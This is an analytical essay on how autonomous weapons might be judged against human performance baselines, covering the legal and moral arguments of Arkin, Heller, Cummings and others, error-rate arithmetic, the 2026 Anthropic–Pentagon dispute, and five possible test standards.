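A short passage in the Department of Defense guidebook of September 2025 is the closest thing to official American guidance. It describes autonomous systems achieving mission effectiveness "by meeting or exceeding human performance baselines", which come from existing training and proficiency standards. A tester would look up what a qualified gunner has to achieve, turn that into measures for each task and check whether the machine meets them. The guidebook also recommends assessing operators continuously, so the baseline can change as they improve.

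The guidebook offers this method as good practice that may not suit every programme, which is weaker than claiming that machines must match people. The method assumes that suitable human standards exist and apply to the machine's work, "which may not always be the case". Some standards are subjective, so experts may score the same performance differently. Others are hard to adapt to machines with new abilities. For example, no soldier qualifies to search 50 square kilometres with 30 drones at once. The tools for applying the method were still in development when the guidebook came out.

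A military gunnery qualification may record how many targets a crew hits and how fast, but not how often the crew would mistakenly fire on a tractor. The guidebook's passage is mainly about mission effectiveness and does not call for measuring how often human operators engage false targets. A drone could therefore meet such a baseline without being any safer for civilians than the crew it replaces.

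### The case from human failings

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known argument for comparing machines with people, which Trabucco and Heller summarize in *Beyond the Ban*. Arkin thinks soldiers have a "dismal record" of obeying the law of war, and that using advanced autonomous weapons could become "a moral requirement" because they would save civilians. He argues that a machine does not need to protect itself, so it can wait for more information even if it is destroyed as a result. It feels no fear, hatred or exhaustion, and does not dismiss new information that conflicts with its expectations. It could also have better sensors, combine information faster and report crimes that soldiers commit.

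Several of these advantages do not require an autonomous weapon. A human operator can use better sensors and software that combines information, and an unarmed camera can record a war crime. Operators who fly drones from a distant base are in no physical danger either. The advantage of patience depends on the mission. A drone with three minutes of battery left cannot wait, nor can an air defence system that has detected what looks like an incoming missile.

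The claim about expectations is also doubtful. Shaya's network was trained on overhead images of only some vehicle types. It mislabelled most overhead images of other vehicles as one of the types in its overhead training images. The network had no emotions, but its error resembles that of the crew in Kabul who expected a white Toyota to carry explosives. Machines lack some human biases but acquire different ones from their training data.

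Trabucco, a political scientist, and Heller, a professor of international law, say the question is empirical and that nobody has done the research systematically. For each principle of the law of war, they propose that researchers list the mental tasks that obeying it requires, measure how well machines and soldiers perform each task now, and estimate how much both could improve. The researchers would then identify the situations in which machines do better and those in which people do.

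One of their examples is a parked civilian truck that carries building supplies. To leave it alone, an attacker has to recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck, that it is civilian, and that its load is not ammunition. A machine might outperform a soldier at the early tasks and fail at the last. The plan would reveal this failure, which an overall accuracy score would hide. The estimates of future improvement are much weaker evidence than the measurements, and a commander could not rely on them to approve a weapon today.

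Trabucco and Heller suspect that machines will eventually outperform people in at least some situations. Their evidence of human error includes the attack on the girls cutting grass in Kunar. Soldiers may expect to see the enemy, and experiments suggest that people holding a gun are more likely to think others are holding one too. They also cite the 1991 Gulf War, in which friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles lost (77%). Like the share of casualties, that percentage depends on how many vehicles the Iraqis destroyed, so it cannot serve as an error rate for a machine to beat.

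Their evidence on machines includes a security system that identifies the weapons people carry through a doorway with nearly 95% accuracy. In a doorway, the light is steady, the distance is fixed and people pass one at a time. The figure also does not show how often the system would report a weapon on an unarmed person, which matters most if the system can fire.

Critics worry that insurgents could trick a robot by hiding their weapons. The lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher reply, in a passage that Trabucco and Heller quote, that weaker forces have for centuries posed as civilians to deceive human opponents. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfection only from machines, but it does not show whether humans or machines detect the trick more often.

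### Certification before the battle

Heller argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and feels no anger. He cites an experiment in which trained naval officers assessed incoming aircraft in six 18-minute scenarios. They ignored how common each kind of aircraft was, gave too little thought to the reliability of their sources, and remembered more of the evidence that supported their conclusions. Experienced officers were as biased as trainees. Biased officers can still reach the right answer, so comparing them with a machine would also require their error rate and the machine's results on the same scenarios.

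Heller concludes that people should use their judgement before the battle, when they choose the kind of target and check that the weapon can recognise it. They have more time then and are less afraid, so he expects them to make fewer mistakes than a soldier or supervisor in combat.

People who are not under fire also make serious mistakes. The engineers who wrote the Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles made them broad enough to include a landing Tornado. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because planners with faulty maps had supplied the wrong coordinates and a review missed the error. Unlike a frightened soldier's mistake, which affects one attack, a programmer's mistake goes into every copy of the weapon. Heller may still be right that errors in battle are more common, but no one has measured how often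 both kinds occur.

The embassy case comes from Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot. She proposed "meaningful human certification" in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). A senior person would first certify that a target is legitimate, and under what conditions. Separately, the weapon would have to prove in objective, rigorous tests that it can identify and attack such targets better than people can. She wants manufacturers to share the burden of proof and to lose their legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

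Cummings thinks existing missiles already outperform human operators against fixed, well-mapped targets such as bridges, because they are more precise than a pilot under stress. But precision in reaching a target does not prevent a wrong choice of target, as the Tomahawk strike on the school in Minab showed. For moving or unexpected targets, she would require a weapon to be "significantly better than humans in similar circumstances". In 2019, she considered the technology far from meeting this standard and wrote that engineers did not know how to test for it. Until they do, her standard effectively bans such weapons, although she opposes a ban in principle.

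Heller adopts her proposal but lowers the standard. He cites her article for the requirement that a weapon perform "at least as well as human soldiers", but her version requires it to perform better than they do. His standard therefore calls for a test of non-inferiority instead of superiority, with an agreed margin for how much worse than humans the weapon may be. A drone with an error rate of 2.2% against the operators' 2% might pass his test but would fail hers.

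Cummings also argues that if autonomous targeting ever proved superior, armed forces would be obliged to use it. This argument needs more premises than her claim about necessity. The tests would have to match the conditions of use, no third option could be better than both the machine and the unaided person, and only performance could matter morally. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College study, rejects at least the last premise in practice. It makes certification one of four pillars, alongside authority, restriction and accountability, so passing a test would not be enough by itself.

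### Fewer errors per attack, more errors in total

A machine with a lower error rate than human operators can still make more errors if it carries out more attacks. Operators who err in 2% of 100 attacks make 2 false engagements, while a machine that errs in 1% of 1,000 attacks makes 10. A machine that halves the error rate reduces the expected number of errors only if it carries out fewer than twice as many attacks.

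A defender of the machine can reply that it also carried out 990 correct attacks, compared with the operators' 98. If the army had sent operators on all 1,000 attacks, they would have made 20 false engagements, ten more than the machine did. The answer therefore depends on whether autonomous weapons replace attacks that people would have made or add new ones.

Experience with targeting software suggests that autonomous weapons would lead to more attacks, since Maven and Lavender both reportedly let armed forces process far more targets than before. Commanders usually attack the most important targets first, so the extra attacks are likely to matter less, but they may be just as dangerous to bystanders. A test standard that sets only an error rate doesn't limit the number of attacks, so an army that wants no more than 2 false engagements from a machine with a 1% error rate would also have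 to set a limit of 200 attacks.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who has written widely on autonomous weapons, emphasises that a faulty one can keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and that other copies can do the same at the same time. A soldier who misidentifies a vehicle may realise the mistake after one shot, or a colleague may intervene. A lower average error rate than that of human operators may therefore not be enough. This doesn't mean that people should do every task, since an army could also reduce the risk by limiting how many copies it launches at once, staggering the attacks, or using several programs with different weaknesses.

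The scale argument extends to whole wars. If machines reduce a country's own losses, its leaders may find it easier to start a war. Heller calls this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons. He thinks it is even stronger than critics realise, because fewer civilian deaths would also make war easier to justify. He replies that most weapons of the past century had the same effect. But an additional war could still kill more people than better targeting saves.

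### What the law asks of each attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians. Trabucco and Heller infer that a state with autonomous weapons will have to use them wherever they are more likely than soldiers to comply with the law.

The same rule limits what a good average can justify, because it applies to each particular attack and the options available at the time. If a drone beats operators overall but does worse in fog, its average doesn't justify sending it into fog. Even a drone that is better than an operator could be the wrong choice if the commander can use a smaller warhead, wait for a clearer view, or call off the attack.

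The law does not require a machine to outperform people before it can be used. If no operator can reach the area and the drone can distinguish targets well enough for the attack to be lawful, it doesn't matter how well an operator would have performed. The law therefore supports comparing the options for each attack, but outperforming the average soldier does not by itself make a machine's use lawful.

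Often, a person could also do the job with a machine's help. In the earlier example with two vetoes, a person and a machine whose errors were independent made far fewer false identifications together than either made alone. A machine that beats the unaided person could still do much worse than the two together. Anyone who wants to remove the operator should therefore have to show that the machine does better alone than with that operator. Comparing the machine with an unaided soldier doesn't show this.

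Heller replies that teams of humans and machines work badly, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Warning operators that the machine makes mistakes can lead them to ignore correct information. People are also bad at watching a screen for hours and then making a hard decision in seconds, and no one could follow every drone in a large swarm.

These are good reasons to doubt a supervisor whose only task is to press a stop button. They are weaker reasons to doubt an operator who chooses the target before seeing the machine's answer, or who checks that answer against separate information such as a no-strike list. As one example, Heller cites scholars who attribute the downing of Iran Air 655 to the crew's lack of trust in Aegis, but the display's design or a changed track number may have caused the error instead.

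Testers can measure how well a team performs, so this part of the dispute does not have to rest on general claims about human nature. The answer may often depend on how much time the operator has.

### Objections that would survive perfect accuracy

Some people would object to an autonomous weapon even if it never attacked a civilian. Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings whom Heller quotes, wrote that a machine cannot do justice to a decision to use force "even if it may be more accurate than humans". He believed a person has to decide afresh in each case. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons are inherently wrong because they fail to respect the humanity of the enemy. Both arguments apply even to soldiers whom the law allows an army to kill. An error rate counts only people who should not have been attacked, so a rate of zero would not resolve either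 objection.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International support, objects that machines that target people reduce them to data points. This objection is strongest when a weapon selects individual people and weaker when it attacks crewed tanks. It has little force when a ship's gun fires at a missile, because nobody is aboard.

Heller's main reply is that an autonomous weapon carries out rules people have given it, so a person, not the weapon, has decided to kill. But that person has decided about a category, such as any tank of a certain model, and may know nothing about the tank the drone finds 20 minutes later. Heyns wants a person to decide about that tank and the people in it. The American directive similarly distinguishes a specific group of targets from a type of target.

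Heller also thinks the critics have a romantic picture of war, in which soldiers see their victims and think about what they are doing. Artillery crews have long killed people they never saw. The critics therefore need to explain why shelling a trench respects the people in it and sending a drone does not. They could answer that the gun crew at least chose that trench at that moment, or that much shelling is wrong too. Their claim is about who may take a life, so it does not depend on soldiers being kind or rational. A person who decides badly can still be answerable for the decision.

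Trabucco and Heller argue that if machines made fewer unlawful attacks, a ban would "prefer more death to less death" just because people were doing the killing. In the example with equal numbers of attacks, a ban would mean one additional false engagement for every 100 attacks. Someone who puts dignity first has to accept those additional errors or explain why they would not occur. Rejecting the dignity argument, however, means accepting that a machine may hunt individual people without anyone considering them individually, as long as its error rate is low enough. Test data can be used to estimate the difference in errors, but not to decide how much dignity is worth.

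The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), citing both legal and moral concerns, wants to rule out autonomous weapons that target human beings. It argues that protecting civilians and soldiers who can no longer fight requires difficult legal assessments "by humans in the context of a specific attack". Trabucco and Heller read this as a prediction that machines will never be able to comply with the law, and reply that nobody knows whether that is true. If the ICRC means only that, its objection would in principle no longer apply once a machine could comply. But the words "by humans" also support the view that the law requires people to make these assessments themselves, however accurate the machine is.

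Trabucco and Heller offer a practical compromise, which is to let a weapon attack only things that are "without question" targetable. Such a weapon would pass over many lawful targets. If it were limited to objects such as missile launchers, it would avoid most of the hard legal assessments, although even these objects may have civilians beside them.

A low error rate also does not answer the objection that nobody can put a drone on trial. Heller thinks critics exaggerate the difference from human soldiers, who usually face no criminal charge for honest mistakes either. The inquiry into the Kabul strike, for example, found no violation of the law. For deliberate crimes, investigators could still pursue the people who programmed the weapon or sent it. The difference is more serious for recklessness, because a hundred engineers, testers and officers may each have contributed a little to the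 fault. Cummings's proposal to end manufacturers' protection from liability would address part of this problem.

### When people are too slow

The baseline can also be too strict. A person needs about half a second to see a problem and respond, according to Cummings, and some attacks leave little more than that. Suppose 1,000 objects approach a base in a month, of which ten are attack drones and the rest are birds, friendly aircraft and civilian drones. Operators without automation stop one attack drone and never fire at anything else. An automatic system stops nine and fires at two harmless objects.

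The operators hardly ever fire, so they hardly ever hit the wrong target, and the system can't match that record. A rule requiring it to do at least as well as the operators on both false engagements and attack drones stopped would forbid its use, and eight more attack drones would get through. A rule that counted only the attack drones stopped would approve almost any automatic system, including one that shot at every bird and aircraft. A human baseline is therefore of little use here, and a fixed limit on wrongful shots, with a minimum share of attackers stopped, makes more sense.

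Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, gave the example of a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond, according to SecurityWeek. He said a human operator might be unable to identify it by eye, while an autonomous response in space would carry little risk because "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you". He also asked who could object to a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers.

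He is right that the risk depends on the surroundings, and there are few bystanders in space. But the weapon first has to establish that the object is attacking someone. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado believed it was a missile heading for them. A laser defending a base may have friendly helicopters and civilian aircraft in view, so its tests would need to include many of both.

Delay can lead to deaths even without such short deadlines. Suppose operators make 1,000 attacks a month and 2% are false engagements, while a new machine making the same attacks would have a rate of 1%. Each month of further testing then results in ten more false engagements than using the machine would. But if the machine's true rate is 4%, each month of early use adds 20. If those are the only possibilities, early use reduces the expected number of false engagements only if the chance that the machine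 is better than the operators is more than two-thirds. An official who says that delay leads to more deaths is relying on an estimate of that chance and should state it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Reliability became part of a public dispute in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission to use it for any lawful purpose.

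Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gave the company's reasons on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that frontier AI systems, the most advanced general models, are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that without proper oversight such weapons cannot exercise the "critical judgment that our highly trained, professional troops exhibit every day". He did not rule out fully autonomous weapons permanently and thought they might prove critical to national defence. He also supported partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine. He said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work together on reliability.

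The statement contains both a fixed standard and a human baseline, but no error rate for either. Anthropic's opinion deserves some weight because the company knows its own product well and was risking a contract worth up to $200 million, but it is not a test result. According to Kyrylenko (2026), Anthropic said in its lawsuit that it had not tested Claude for this use. The public evidence therefore shows that nobody had demonstrated Claude's reliability as a weapon, but includes no measurement of how unreliable it would be. The reference to trained troops also assumes that humans perform to a high standard, which the experiments and strikes described earlier only partly support.

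The statement also doesn't apply to every autonomous weapon. Michael Horowitz said on ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 armed forces have deployed such weapons since the early 1980s, including the Phalanx ship gun, and that these often follow fixed rules. ARI, which wants Congress to set a minimum level of human involvement by law, argues that the urgent change is the spread of modern AI into many more settings than those older, more limited systems. A good record for Phalanx is weak evidence of how well a general AI model would choose targets in a town.

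The Pentagon's reply was mostly about rules and authority. Breaking Defense quoted Michael as saying the department already had many regulations on autonomy, including for a drone swarm that approaches faster than people can react. Defense Daily reported that he also said the Pentagon did not intend to use AI to fire weapons without human involvement. Officials went further in Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities*, saying such uses were already prohibited and companies could not dictate how the military used their systems.

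The Pentagon's own directive does not forbid such uses, despite the claim that the rules do. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person can meet this requirement by assessing the situation and deciding to send a weapon that then operates by itself, without anyone having to approve each attack. The report adds that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

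It was unclear whether the Pentagon still required human judgment. In March, Human Rights Watch wrote in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that a January Pentagon memo had "apparently" removed the requirement, but the Congressional Research Service still listed it in April.

The two sides also disagree about what they said in private. Michael told Pirate Wires that when he raised the 90-second missile attack, Anthropic's representatives suggested he call them whenever he needed an exception. Anthropic reportedly called this account "patently false". If the company had asked for such calls, its rule would not have worked in cases where people are too slow to respond. A written exception for missile defence would avoid this problem.

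President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology on February 27, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company". A federal appeals court upheld the designation on September 25 (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). One judge dissented, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

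The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility, though the rehearing could change that. The majority did not decide what error rate the Secretary should accept, and neither side has proposed one.

### Five possible standards

An army could set a standard by comparing the machine with the average operator, the best operator, or a person whom the machine assists. It could also set a fixed limit on errors, or require the machine to match operators in every test cell. In the invented example below, 90% of the non-targets a unit meets are in open desert and 10% are at the edge of a town. Each figure is the share of non-targets attacked.

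| | Desert | Edge of town | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average operator | 2% | 6% | 2.4% |
| Best operator | 1% | 2% | 1.1% |
| Operator with the machine's help | 0.4% | 3% | 0.66% |
| Machine alone | 0.5% | 12% | 1.65% |

The machine beats the average operator overall but loses to the best operator and to the assisted one. It meets a fixed limit of 2% on the error rate but not a limit of 1%. If it has to match human operators in every test cell, it passes in the desert but fails near the town.

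**The average operator** is the easiest human baseline to beat, and a few poor performers can make it even easier. In Kogler's rifle-range test, two of the 12 shooters fired at every friendly silhouette. Leaving them out lowers the group's error rate with clear goggles from 33% to about 20%. If an army could retrain or reassign such people, it should do so before using their errors to justify a machine.

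Requiring a machine to beat the best human operator sets a high standard, but that operator is hard to identify. Suppose 20 operators all have a true error rate of 5% and each judges 50 scenes. There is an 80% chance that at least one of them makes no errors, and testers might then require the machine to make none either, even though that operator was only lucky. The best operator may also be unavailable when the attack takes place. A more practical baseline is the performance of the people who would otherwise do the job, measured on enough scenes to limit the effect of luck.

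**The assisted operator** is the right comparison when a person has time to take part, because that is what an army gives up when it removes the person. The result depends on training, workload and the time allowed for each decision, so testers would have to repeat the comparison if any of these changed. The comparison does not apply to a drone that has lost its radio link to its operator.

**A fixed ceiling** on the error rate can be used even where no human baseline exists, and it doesn't loosen when humans perform badly. But someone has to choose the number. A ceiling of 1% would reject the machine in the example while operators with an error rate of 2.4% kept doing the task. In a task where operators err only 0.1% of the time, the same ceiling would allow a machine with ten times their error rate.

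**Parity in every test cell** protects people who could face more danger even when the average error rate falls. For every 1,000 non-targets, the average operator attacks 24, 18 in the desert and six near the town. The machine attacks between 16 and 17, but 12 of them are near the town. The total falls by almost a third, but the danger to the townspeople doubles, and they could reasonably object that greater safety in the desert does not compensate them.

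Parity is also the standard that takes the most trials to prove. Showing that the machine's 0.5% error rate in the desert is lower than the operators' 2% would take about 860 trials each for the machine and the operators. Repeating that in all 480 cells of the earlier example would take more than 400,000 trials each.

All five standards need a second requirement for missed targets, since a drone that never fires would pass every one of them.

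The army can make a different choice for each set of conditions. If it uses the machine alone in the desert and average operators near the town, together they attack between 10 and 11 of every 1,000 non-targets, fewer than if it used either one in both places. If it can spare assisted operators for both places, the number falls to between six and seven. The machine's good average would have justified sending it everywhere, which is worse than both of these arrangements.
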